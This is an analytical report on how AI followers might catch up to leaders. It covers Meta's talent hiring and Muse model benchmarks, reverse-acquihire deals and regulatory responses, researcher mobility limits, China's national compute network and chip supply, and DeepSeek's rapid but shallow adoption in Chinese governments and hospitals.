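Meta offered researchers more than money. According to Epoch AI, Zuckerberg hand-delivered soup to some of them and promised the laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute". Starting in late 2025, Meta also signed large deals to rent chips from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. A follower with few chips would find it harder to attract such researchers at any salary, because they need chips for their experiments.

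Some people left almost at once. *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* reports that two researchers who had supposedly quit the laboratory's core group had never started there, according to Meta. Chaya Nayak, a director of product management, left the wider organization for OpenAI. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI teams, and in November Yann LeCun, who had founded the company's original AI research group, announced plans to leave and start a company. Scale also cut about 200 employees and 500 contractors, or roughly 14 percent of its workforce, a month after the deal, according to Particle.news' *Meta Accelerates Superintelligence Effort With Fresh Hires, Scale AI Layoffs*.

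### How close the new team came to the leaders

The laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) ranked it fourth on the firm's index with 52 points, behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18 a year earlier, but the comparison exaggerates the improvement because Maverick answered without the long step-by-step reasoning that newer models use. Muse Spark fell short in coding and agentic work, according to *Life After Llama*, and these were the leaders' strongest areas. Its score dropped to 43 when Artificial Analysis later made the index harder.

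Meta then released improved models every month or two. Artificial Analysis revised the index several times, so scores in this table can be compared within a row but not between rows.

| 2026 | Meta's best model | Score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | 60 |
| August | Muse Spark 1.2 | 54 | 61 |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 | 62 | 66 |
| Mid-October | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | 58 |

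The first two rows come from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) and *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026). The September score, from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), is for a version that only Meta's partners could use; the public version scored one point lower. That month Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Meta third among developers, after Anthropic and OpenAI. The October scores come from Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026).

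Two weeks later, Meta looked further behind. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of the index, with harder tests and 60 percent of the weight on tests with private questions or answers. Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places, led by Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 points. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50, so Muse Wonder Full can have scored at most 50. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36 on the Intelligence* (2026) puts the ordinary Muse Wonder at 44, two points below Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

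The gap probably widened because the earlier tests had become too easy to separate the best models, or because developers had tuned their models to those tests. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) acknowledges the general problem and presents evidence that the new models handle unfamiliar tasks better than Muse Spark did. On either version of the index, Meta had clearly rejoined the leading group, but by late October it ranked fourth at best among developers.

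New compute also contributed to the recovery. Meta trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, its huge new data center, which the laboratory could not have used in 2025. But Meta already owned many chips when it released Llama 4, so a shortage of compute does not easily explain that model's failure. The new researchers and the reorganization around them probably account for much of the improvement, though nobody can separate their effect from that of the new chips.

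By Meta's account, the overhaul began in about August 2025, 14 months before Muse Wonder's release in October 2026. The first model came eight months after the overhaul began and ten months after the Scale deal. Meta had also taken about two months after Llama 4 to decide what to do, so it needed a year to go from recognizing the problem to releasing a competitive model. A follower that went through the same process during a 12-month takeoff would finish just as the takeoff ended.

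### License-and-hire deals

A company in a hurry can also take most of a working team at once. It could buy the team's employer, but since 2024 large technology companies have often preferred an arrangement that lawyers call a reverse acquihire. Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026) describes it as hiring a startup's top people and licensing its technology without acquiring the company. Such a deal usually works as follows:

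1. The buyer offers jobs to the founders and the employees it wants.
2. It pays the startup for a license to its technology, usually a non-exclusive one.
3. The startup uses the money to pay its investors, who would otherwise lose much of what they had put in.
4. The startup may also agree not to sue the buyer for taking its staff.
5. The startup remains a separate company, with its remaining employees and customers.

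Microsoft's deal with Inflection, a chatbot developer, had all five parts. Microsoft paid $620 million for the license and $30 million for a promise not to sue, according to American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*. Other companies have since paid much more.

| Buyer and startup | Announced | Price | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | $650 million | Co-founders and most employees |
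| Amazon and Adept | June 2024 | Undisclosed | Founders and about 66 percent of employees |
| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | Reportedly $2.7 billion | Both founders and part of the research team |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | Reportedly $2.4 billion | Chief executive and some staff |
| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | $20 billion | Founder and other top staff |

Groq designs chips, and the other four made AI models or software. The prices are hard to compare because each covers both a license and a team. Google took no ownership stake in Windsurf, according to PYMNTS. Meta bought almost half of Scale rather than only licensing its technology.

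The main attraction of these licensing deals is speed. In an ordinary American merger of this size, the companies must notify the government and usually wait at least 30 days, and a full investigation can take a year. A buyer that licenses the technology and hires the staff can avoid this wait if the deal does not count as an acquisition. Microsoft announced on March 19, 2024 that it had already hired the Inflection staff, and Google announced the Windsurf deal just as OpenAI's plan to buy the company fell through. *Reverse Acqui-Hires and the Quiet Consolidation of Big Tech* (Shannon, 2026) argues that companies design these deals to bypass merger review and its delays. The buyer also avoids taking on employees, products and legal liabilities it does not want.

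These deals mobilize staff for the buyer by taking them from another company. Inflection and Adept had both been training their own models, and neither remained a serious competitor at the frontier. Absorbing two or three small followers may make a large follower a better check on the leader, but it leaves fewer independent companies to resist if the large follower itself takes the lead.

### What regulators decided

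Britain's Competition and Markets Authority made the clearest ruling. In *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, it found that the Inflection deal was a merger under British law but did not threaten a substantial loss of competition. The law applies when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct, so the authority had to consider whether a hired team could count as an enterprise. The law firm Weil notes that most of Inflection's employees had followed its co-founders to Microsoft.

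According to the CMA's *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024), the formal inquiry opened on July 16, 2024 and ended on September 4. By then the Inflection team had been at Microsoft for more than five months.

The European Commission also regarded the Inflection deal as a merger. The deal was too small for the Commission to review on its own initiative, so seven national governments asked it to investigate. In September 2024 the EU's highest court ruled, in a different case, that countries cannot refer mergers they have no power to review themselves. All seven withdrew their requests, and the Commission dropped the matter without deciding whether the deal harmed competition.

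American regulators have criticized these deals but not stopped them. In January 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said the agency was beginning to examine whether companies used them to evade merger review. LexisNexis reported at the time that regulators had not unwound any of the deals. In February Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal asked the FTC and the Justice Department to block or reverse any that broke antitrust law. Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) lists Meta's investment in Scale among the three deals that most concerned the senators. *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the FTC's top antitrust official went further in March, saying the deals appeared designed solely to avoid reporting requirements.

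A deal would be hard to reverse. A court could cancel the license or make the buyer sell its shares, but it could hardly order researchers to return to their old jobs. By the time a case ended, the buyer would have learned most of what the researchers knew. If governments want these deals to remain available to followers but not to the leader, they will need a rule that applies before the staff move.

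### What recruits bring and what they leave behind

Experienced researchers know which methods worked at their last employer and which failed, so a follower that hires them can skip some expensive experiments. Much of this knowledge, like the know-how of Iran's nuclear scientists, is hard to write down.

Trade secret law bars recruits from bringing their former employer's code, data or model weights. They also lose the colleagues who maintained the training software. Meta says it rebuilt its technical systems "from first principles" after the reorganization. This took most of a year, even though Meta had chips, money and some of the world's best-paid researchers. America's wartime aircraft makers also needed time to turn new managers into teams.

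There is good evidence from another industry on how changing employers affects performance. In *Can They Take It With Them?*, Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda (2008) followed leading stock analysts who switched firms. On average, their performance fell immediately and stayed lower for at least five years. Analysts who moved alone or to firms with weaker support did worst, while those who moved with colleagues or to firms with better support showed no significant decline.

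Stock analysts mostly work in small groups, so the comparison with AI research is loose, but it suggests that license-and-hire deals are attractive because they can move a whole team. Meta, by contrast, recruited its first 11 researchers from four companies. The findings also suggest that followers that are already strong have an advantage. Meta could give its recruits an enormous data center and thousands of engineers, which a government starting a laboratory from nothing could not offer.

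### Limits on leaving

How easily a follower can hire from the leader depends partly on where the leader is. Most leading American laboratories have their headquarters in California, which does not enforce non-compete agreements, contracts that stop employees from joining a rival for some time after they leave. This made Meta's recruitment much easier. Britain enforces them if they are reasonable, and Google DeepMind has reportedly held some of its British staff to terms of up to a year, during which a researcher could miss an entire takeoff.

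Non-compete agreements reduce movement between employers. Michigan began to enforce them in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an older law that had barred them. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) found that the state's inventors then changed employers less often than inventors elsewhere. The effect was largest for specialists in narrow technical fields, and people who know how to train very large models fit that description.

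Moving between countries is harder. In September 2025 the United States imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for H-1B visas, which American employers use to hire skilled foreigners. Meta could easily afford the fee, but a small company or a university might not be able to. China has tried to keep its experts at home. Early in 2025 its authorities reportedly advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States, and DeepSeek reportedly held some employees' passports. In January 2026 the Chinese commerce ministry said it would review Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore.

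In a crisis, governments would probably tighten all these limits. A leading country could bar researchers with sensitive knowledge from working for foreign companies, as many countries already do with weapons designers. American followers might still be able to hire from an American leader, but foreign followers would have to depend on the researchers they already had.

### Agents in place of researchers

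AI agents could make these limits matter less. Agents already do a growing share of AI research, and if they come to do most of what a researcher does, a follower that cannot hire enough people could run more agents instead, for which it would need more chips. Agents also avoid the delays that Meta faced, because every copy starts with the same skills and can begin work as soon as someone gives it access to the code.

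A simple calculation shows which followers would gain. Suppose that an agent needs ten chips to do one researcher's work:

research staff = people + (chips for agents ÷ 10)

| Developer | People | Chips for agents | Staff, including agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 1,000 | 100,000 | 11,000 |
| Follower short of chips | 500 | 10,000 | 1,500 |
| Follower short of people | 50 | 100,000 | 10,050 |

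All the numbers are invented. Without agents, the leader has twice as many staff as the follower that is short of chips. Agents triple that follower's staff, but the leader then has more than seven times as many. The follower that is short of people starts with a twentieth of the leader's staff, and agents let it almost catch up.

The leader also has better agents. If its model could do the same work with half the chips, it would have the equivalent of 21,000 researchers. That is 14 times as many as the follower short of chips and about twice as many as the other follower.

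Agents would therefore help Moonshot, which has 300 employees and few chips, less than they would help Google, Meta or a government that controls many data centers. Such a government could start with an open-weight model, or rent agents from the leader as long as the leader allowed it.

The leader's advantage could be smaller than these figures suggest. Research has diminishing returns, because many agents working at once will often try the same ideas or wait for one another's results. If progress rose only with the square root of staff, a 14-to-1 advantage in staff would make research only 3.7 times as fast. People may also still be needed to choose problems and judge results, in which case a follower with excellent researchers would keep some of its advantage.

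The need for experiments, by contrast, would hold back a follower that is short of chips. Researchers and agents both test their ideas by training models, which takes chips that could otherwise run more agents. That follower would have to choose between having more ideas and testing them, while the leader could do more of both.

The change would also make it harder for followers to catch up by hiring a leader's staff. The ten people Meta hired from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in June 2025 could accept a better offer and take their experience with them. Rivals cannot hire agents away in this manner, so a leader that did most of its research with agents would have fewer people for them to recruit, and those people might know less about how the work was done.

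## China's national computing network and domestic chips

If AI agents do most AI research, followers will need many chips, and Chinese developers are short of them. China's government is linking data centers across the country so that users can share their capacity. If it had gathered every AI chip in China at the end of 2025, it would have had slightly more computing power than OpenAI alone was using. New chips are harder to get. Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power in 2026 as Nvidia.

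### Who runs the network and what it does

China's demand for computing is growing fastest in the east, while the north and west have cheap power. The "Eastern Data, Western Compute" program, launched in 2021, therefore steers data centers toward places with plenty of wind and sun. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) reports that renewable electricity in Inner Mongolia costs about 0.35 yuan (5 cents) per kilowatt-hour, and that the climate cools servers naturally for nearly ten months a year.

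In 2022 China's government began the National Unified Computing Power Network, to pool computing capacity much as an electrical grid pools the output of power stations. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, calls it China's most ambitious attempt to centralize compute. By September 2026 the network had eight hubs, ten clusters of data centers and more than 70 data links between the hubs and other key regions. A national platform was connecting regional ones, and more than 10,000 companies were using its marketplace for computing services.

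Several bodies share control of the network. A Communist Party commission under Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees technology strategy, according to CSIS. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, is drafting the network's next stage. State telecom companies do much of the building. They accounted for more than half of the large data center tenders in the first seven months of 2026, according to *China accelerates data center expansion as the West faces mounting opposition* (Wu, 2026).

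Bloomberg revealed the planning agency's draft in June 2026. According to *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026), the draft calls for spending about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years and creating a single grid by 2028, which China Mobile and China Telecom would mostly operate. Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the core technology, including the AI chips. The spending would average $59 billion a year, less than a tenth of what four American companies plan to invest in 2026. But state money matters more in China because its AI companies earn so little. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading ones have about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

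Engineers expect a much longer timetable for the network than planners do. In July 2026, Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory, said in China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) that about 70 percent of the country's computing resources were already in a database that updates in real time. He expected the network to begin coordinating computing tasks over the next five years, but only within companies or between partners. He said moving tasks freely between providers could take one or two decades.

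China has therefore mostly completed only a register of computing resources. It would still help in an emergency because a live database would not go out of date as the American army's prewar factory surveys did. Officials would still have to take the chips from whoever was using them.

### How much capacity is working

China's official total for AI computing capacity was 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, up 177 percent in a year. An exaflop is a quintillion calculations per second. The published total does not specify the precision of those calculations, which makes a large difference because chips work faster with shorter numbers. An H100 performs 989 trillion calculations per second at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits:

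- At 16 bits: 2,185 exaflops ÷ 989 teraflops ≈ 2.2 million H100e
- At 8 bits: 2,185 exaflops ÷ 1,979 teraflops ≈ 1.1 million H100e

The same problem affects a well-known comparison by CSIS, which calculated that the leading American laboratories would have roughly 30 times the 300 exaflops that China was aiming for by 2025. China's target was for 32-bit calculations, according to *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), but CSIS credited each H100 with a speed it reaches only at much lower precision, so the ratio exaggerates the gap.

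Investment in AI computing projects in China came to 728.8 billion yuan ($109 billion) in the first three quarters of 2026. Wu reports that only 13.6 percent of the projects were operating and 71.6 percent were still in planning or preparation, but expects many to be finished in 2027.

There is little good evidence on how much finished capacity stands idle. In the Horinger New Area of Inner Mongolia, where Huawei has a large site, about 76 percent of server racks are reportedly occupied, leaving nearly a quarter without hardware. The occupancy rate does not measure how heavily the installed chips are used.

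Satellite images give firmer evidence about individual sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site had 81,000 H100e of computing power in August 2026, provided by the company's own Ascend chips. Builders started clearing the land in October 2023.

| Date | Months since clearing began | Capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 20 | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | 31 | 41,000 |
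| August 2026 | 34 | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (projected) | 38 | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (projected) | 52 | 141,000 |

The whole Horinger site has 7 percent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Its buildings took an average of about two years to go from the start of shell construction to running near full capacity, which is no faster than a typical American project. Abilene reached about 1 million H100 equivalents in 29 months. Satellite images cannot show whether Huawei's builders were slow or were waiting for chips.

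Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, near Beijing, shows how much the choice of chip matters. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) puts its power and cost at about 170 megawatts and $6.4 billion, almost exactly the same as Horinger's, but its capacity at only 32,000 H100e. Alibaba seems to have filled the site with H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with earlier American export rules.

A much larger site belongs to Z.ai, the Beijing company that develops the GLM models. TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026) reported in July that construction was complete and part of the site was running. The information came from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, and Z.ai did not immediately respond to Chang's questions for *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre* (2026). Neither article gives the number of chips or a date for the rest of the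 site to start running.

Filling the site's full gigawatt would take about 480,000 H100e at Horinger's present ratio of computing power to electricity. Epoch AI's projection for Horinger's next building, which will use newer Huawei chips, implies about 270,000. Z.ai would need the equivalent of a third to a half of Huawei's 2026 output, and many other Chinese companies want the same chips.

### Why scattered chips suit inference better than training

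Developers usually train a large model by giving many groups of chips the same model and different parts of the data. Each group calculates how to adjust the model's parameters. The groups must then combine their adjustments before any of them can start the next step, so slow chips or connections delay the whole run.

Distance makes this worse. Nvidia's chips exchange data at 900 gigabytes per second within a rack but only 100 gigabytes per second outside it, according to Epoch AI. Suppose that two cities are training a model with a trillion parameters and that each adjustment takes 2 bytes. Each city then has 2 terabytes to send at every step. Over a connection of 100 gigabytes per second, the transfer takes 20 seconds:

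2,000 GB ÷ 100 GB per second = 20 seconds

If the calculations also take 20 seconds, the chips are idle half the time. Engineers can reduce this idle time by compressing the adjustments, exchanging them less often or calculating while the data is in transit, but some of these methods can make the training less effective.

Mixing different chips adds further problems because they finish their work at different times, run different software and may not support the same number formats. Huawei's Ascend 910C, for example, has no built-in support for the 8-bit format that the H100 uses. Using only one type of Chinese chip can also cause problems. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with Huawei's engineers on site, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia chips. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented.

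Chinese companies are making progress with large single-site clusters of domestic chips. Sugon, a state-backed server maker, announced a cluster of 100,000 chips in July 2026. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines Meituan's claim.

Claims about training across long distances deserve more caution. A research network linking 40 Chinese cities is supposed to reach 98 percent of a single data center's efficiency, according to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*. A result for one network and one kind of work would not show that a developer could train a frontier model on whatever chips those cities have.

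Inference is much easier to spread across sites because users' requests don't depend on each other. Each site can load a version of the model adapted to its own chips, and software can send each request to a site with room. Only the request and the answer have to travel. The delay between Inner Mongolia and Beijing is at most 5 milliseconds, too short to notice in an answer that takes several seconds. Z.ai has bought XCore Sigma, a company whose software helps run models on chips from different makers.

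Huawei also designs chips for separate parts of inference. Processing a prompt takes a lot of calculation, while generating the answer requires the chip to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly. The Ascend 950PR, which has slower memory, handles prompt processing. The 950DT has faster memory and is better suited to generating answers.

Pooling could still help training indirectly. If the government moved ordinary users to scattered chips, it could free the largest clusters for one laboratory to train on. Scattered chips could also run research agents, although the agents would need some of the larger clusters for their experiments.

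### Huawei and the memory shortage

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, so Huawei's output will provide only 3.8 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's (880,000 H100 equivalents against 23 million). At the most favorable end of Epoch AI's range for Huawei, the figure is 6 percent.

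The main limit on Huawei's chip production is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips connected to the processor by thousands of very fine wires. Without it, a powerful processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Stacking the chips is difficult, and CXMT, China's leading memory maker, has only recently begun to do it in volume.

Huawei has managed so far largely by using foreign memory. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM before American export controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Its estimate of this year's production shows how few of Huawei's chips use Chinese HBM:

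| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The amounts of smuggled memory are particularly uncertain. Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

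Analysts expect the Chinese memory maker CXMT to increase the number of wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. Even then, Huawei could make only about 1 million H100e a year with Chinese HBM alone, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable memory would shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte would grow from 2.7-fold to ninefold.

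That second gap exists because American controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of China. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as Nvidia's supplier, TSMC. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese companies to produce equivalent machines until after 2030.

Under very optimistic assumptions about memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That would be close to all the AI computing power sold worldwide by the end of 2025, but less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. For a follower facing a takeoff within a few years, 2030 may be too late. Emergency orders would not help much, because even with an existing factory, a chip takes about five months to finish once work starts on its memory wafers.

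H100e may somewhat understate what Huawei's chips can do in inference. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output with Chinese HBM would be 3.2 percent of Nvidia's in 2028. But Huawei's weaker software makes the chips harder to use fully.

### Licensed, smuggled and rented chips

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. As of July 2026, exporters needed a license for the most powerful chips, and officials refused licenses for China unless they had approved an exception, according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). The fact sheet also lists gaps in the system, such as resale through companies in other countries and the lack of a permanent law behind the controls.

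U.S. export rules have changed often, and China has imposed limits of its own. The United States began requiring licenses to export the H20 chip to China in April 2025 and eased the restriction in July. China then restricted imports of the chip. It evidently accepts some shortage now to build up its own suppliers.

The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that if a change in US policy allowed exports of three million H200s to China in 2026, they would provide more AI computing power than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would equal 3 million H100e, more than China's estimated stock at the end of 2025.

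Smuggling has been China's largest way around the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the total smuggled in two ways. The first started with the nearly 300,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips described in indictments and news reports, then adjusted for undetected cases, giving a median of about 530,000 H100e. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each was likely to sell, giving a median of about 700,000. Combining the two methods gave 660,000.

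Trade records also point to large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Prosecutors have since broken up several large operations, which may reduce smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought in about 480,000 H100e in 2025. Even if they doubled that rate in a crisis, they would bring in only about 80,000 a month.

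Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, and nobody seems to know how many. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The upper figure is a ceiling based on what the cloud companies own minus what American laboratories rent. If the true number is near the middle of the range, rented chips could provide more computing power than all the chips inside China. Rented chips would be unreliable in a confrontation, as Moonshot's abandoned Indonesian deal showed.

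### What pooling every chip would achieve

If smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's total, as Epoch AI estimates, the country had about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025. A second comparison gives a slightly lower figure. The 300,000 H100e in known cases equal about a quarter of what China imported legally or made itself:

300,000 × 4 = 1.2 million

1.2 million + 660,000 = 1.86 million

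Both totals slightly exceed OpenAI's 1.74 million, but the comparison depends heavily on how much smugglers really brought in:

| Smuggled chips (H100e) | China's total | Compared with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 (low estimate) | 1.49 million | 86 percent |
| 660,000 (median) | 1.86 million | 107 percent |
| 1.6 million (high estimate) | 2.8 million | 161 percent |

The table treats the 1.2 million as exact, but it is also uncertain. OpenAI's figure is probably more reliable because Epoch AI derived it from the company's own disclosure of how much power its data centers have.

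A real pool would be smaller. Some chips have failed or are still in boxes, and owners of smuggled ones have reason to keep them out of any database that American investigators might see. Suppose that the government could obtain half of the 1.86 million, and that mixed chips and slow connections reduced their usefulness to 70 percent:

1.86 million × 0.5 × 0.7 ≈ 650,000 H100e

That would be about as much as SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. Both percentages are only illustrations, but a laboratory with that much compute would be far better equipped than Moonshot or DeepSeek. It could also use nearly all of its compute for research, while OpenAI was using about half of its compute to serve customers. On those assumptions, China's national laboratory would have about three-quarters as much research compute as OpenAI, at least until OpenAI also moved chips from serving customers to research.

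Taking half of the country's chips would force many companies to ration or close their AI services. Daily use of Chinese language models has grown more than a thousandfold in two years, according to Wu, and Moonshot was already turning subscribers away in July 2026. The cloud companies would lose the revenue that pays for new data centers, and Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba might have to stop work on competing models. In the scenario *AI 2027*, China goes further and nationalizes its AI research.

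Officials would initially have to deal with only a few owners. Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance bought Nvidia's early export chips, and the state controls the telecom companies. China received about 790,000 of those chips, according to CSIS. If each transfer took one to four months, as the American rentals did, China could probably move a large amount of inference capacity to one laboratory within six months. Assembling a new training cluster would take longer if workers had to move the chips to one site.

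Pooling also provides only a one-time gain, while the leaders keep adding chips. Abilene alone grew by about 750,000 H100e between the end of 2025 and November 2026, nearly as much as Huawei's entire output for the year.

### How far state direction can go

Those who expect China to scale up quickly have good evidence on every point except chips. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) ranks China ahead of the G7 countries and their partners in energy and level with them in AI models. Local opposition and rising electricity prices have stopped some data centers in Europe and the United States, while Chinese construction continues. Beijing can also direct state companies to build sites that would take years to pay for themselves, whereas American officials in the summer of 1940 had to argue with aircraft makers about taxes.

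CSIS argues more carefully that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in one laboratory. Writing before the end of 2025, it judged that China could already match the largest American training runs, which then used about 100,000 chips, and could perhaps keep up as they grew to 300,000–500,000. It expected the strategy of concentrating chips to fail once a single model needed millions of them.

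The largest American sites have grown quickly since then. Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100e, judging by its size relative to Horinger. Concentrating compute in one Chinese laboratory could still keep it close to the frontier for a while, especially if it found more efficient methods, but the amount of compute needed keeps rising.

China cannot close the gap quickly by spending more. Horinger cost about $79,000 per H100e. At that price, the $295 billion plan would buy about 3.7 million H100e, even if China spent nothing on the network itself. Huawei would need more than four years to make that many at its 2026 rate, and its stockpile of foreign memory is running out. James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, also doubts that Chinese factories can supply enough chips by 2028. China cannot yet make the most advanced chipmaking machines, whereas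 the United States could make more of the machine tools it was short of in 1940.

A crisis could worsen the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply, such as from a conflict over Taiwan.

China's buildings and power supplies still give it latent power. American developers often have to wait for electricity even when they have chips on order, while China already has powered sites that lack chips. If Washington allowed large exports of H200s, or CXMT solved its memory problems early, Chinese companies could start using the new chips within weeks or months of delivery. American intelligence might not see how much they had installed. CSIS suggests that China could hide large clusters at aluminum smelters, where nobody would notice the extra demand for power, and that the United States might discover major Chinese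 advances only one to two years later.

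## DeepSeek's spread through China in 2025: how fast a model can be put to use

A country with good models and plenty of chips will gain little from them unless its hospitals, ministries and factories change how they work. China tried to make this change very quickly after DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons step by step, in January 2025. By early March, dozens of governments and hundreds of hospitals had installed R1, but many of them then made little use of it.

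### The rush to install

Shenzhen was among the first cities to adopt R1. In early February, its Longgang district was running the model on its own systems for more than 20,000 civil servants, according to China Daily (2025). By the middle of the month, at least eight cities had announced that they were using DeepSeek, the Guangzhou Municipal Government reported. *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025) cites a Chinese think tank's count of 72 provincial and city governments by early March. Ningbo Zhoushan Port said it was using the model to track cargo and vehicles at its gates. Many of the first uses were modest. Guiyang started with a chatbot, a public hotline and an emergency dispatch system, and Beijing with an assistant that helps businesses fill in forms.

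Hospitals adopted DeepSeek just as fast. In *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues searched the websites and social media accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals. The first hospital installed DeepSeek on February 10, and 33 had installed it within a month. Only 15 more followed by late June. Shen reports in *DeepSeek's AI in hospitals is 'too fast, too soon'* that at least 300 hospitals nationwide had adopted DeepSeek by early March.

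R1's weights were free, and a hospital could run them on its own machines without sending patient records to DeepSeek or relying on its overloaded servers. Political pressure also led officials to decide quickly. China's leaders encouraged local governments to speed up their use of AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The Star's *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI* (2025) reports that the Communist Party chief in Zhengzhou urged senior officials to "deeply study and master" models such as DeepSeek's.

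The armed forces also showed interest, though on a small scale. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of military procurement documents over six months for tools based on DeepSeek's models. The procurement platform publishes about 25,000 notices a day. Reuters (Taipei Times, 2025) found a dozen tenders that mentioned DeepSeek but could not verify all the documents behind the larger count. The interest has lasted. In April 2026, Georgetown University researchers who had reviewed three years of procurement documents concluded in CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that the Chinese military was actively adopting commercial language models.

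### What became of the installations

Many organizations bought an "all-in-one machine", a server with DeepSeek already installed. Early in the year buyers took whatever was in stock, and one leading manufacturer raised its price from 1.3 million yuan (about $180,000) to around 1.5 million in two months. *The latest notes on DeepSeek's all-in-one machine* (Zhao, 2025) found that the boom had faded by July. Inquiries had fallen from hundreds a day in April to little more than ten. Zhao asked many people in the industry about returning customers, and only one vendor reported any repeat sales, two machines for a research institute.

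A dealer who had sold 20 or 30 machines told Zhao that only one was really in use. It belonged to a trading company with hundreds of stores, which had installed its own model to answer customers. One employee could now manage four or five stores instead of one or two, and the company expected to recover its costs the following year. State companies and local governments had often bought a machine just to show that they had one. Even the leading vendors sold supporting software with only 10 to 20 percent of their machines.

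Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translated Zhao's article in his newsletter, ChinAI, and gave his verdict in the issue's title, *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*. The evidence is anecdotal, since it comes largely from salespeople. Some customers may also have used cloud services instead of buying machines.

Jiang and colleagues found 58 installations of DeepSeek in hospitals. Of these, 35 were meant to help with diagnosis, but hospitals mentioned a prior assessment for only 21 of the 58. The researchers also reviewed 27 studies of DeepSeek's medical performance, and none had tested a system that a hospital had installed.

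Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Application, Educational Value, and Ethical Concerns of DeepSeek in Healthcare*, surveyed 571 medical staff at 102 Chinese institutions. About 43 percent said their institution had installed DeepSeek, but 80 percent had never used it to help write clinical notes:

- Staff at institutions with DeepSeek: 571 × 0.433 ≈ 247
- Staff who had used it for notes: 571 × 0.196 ≈ 112

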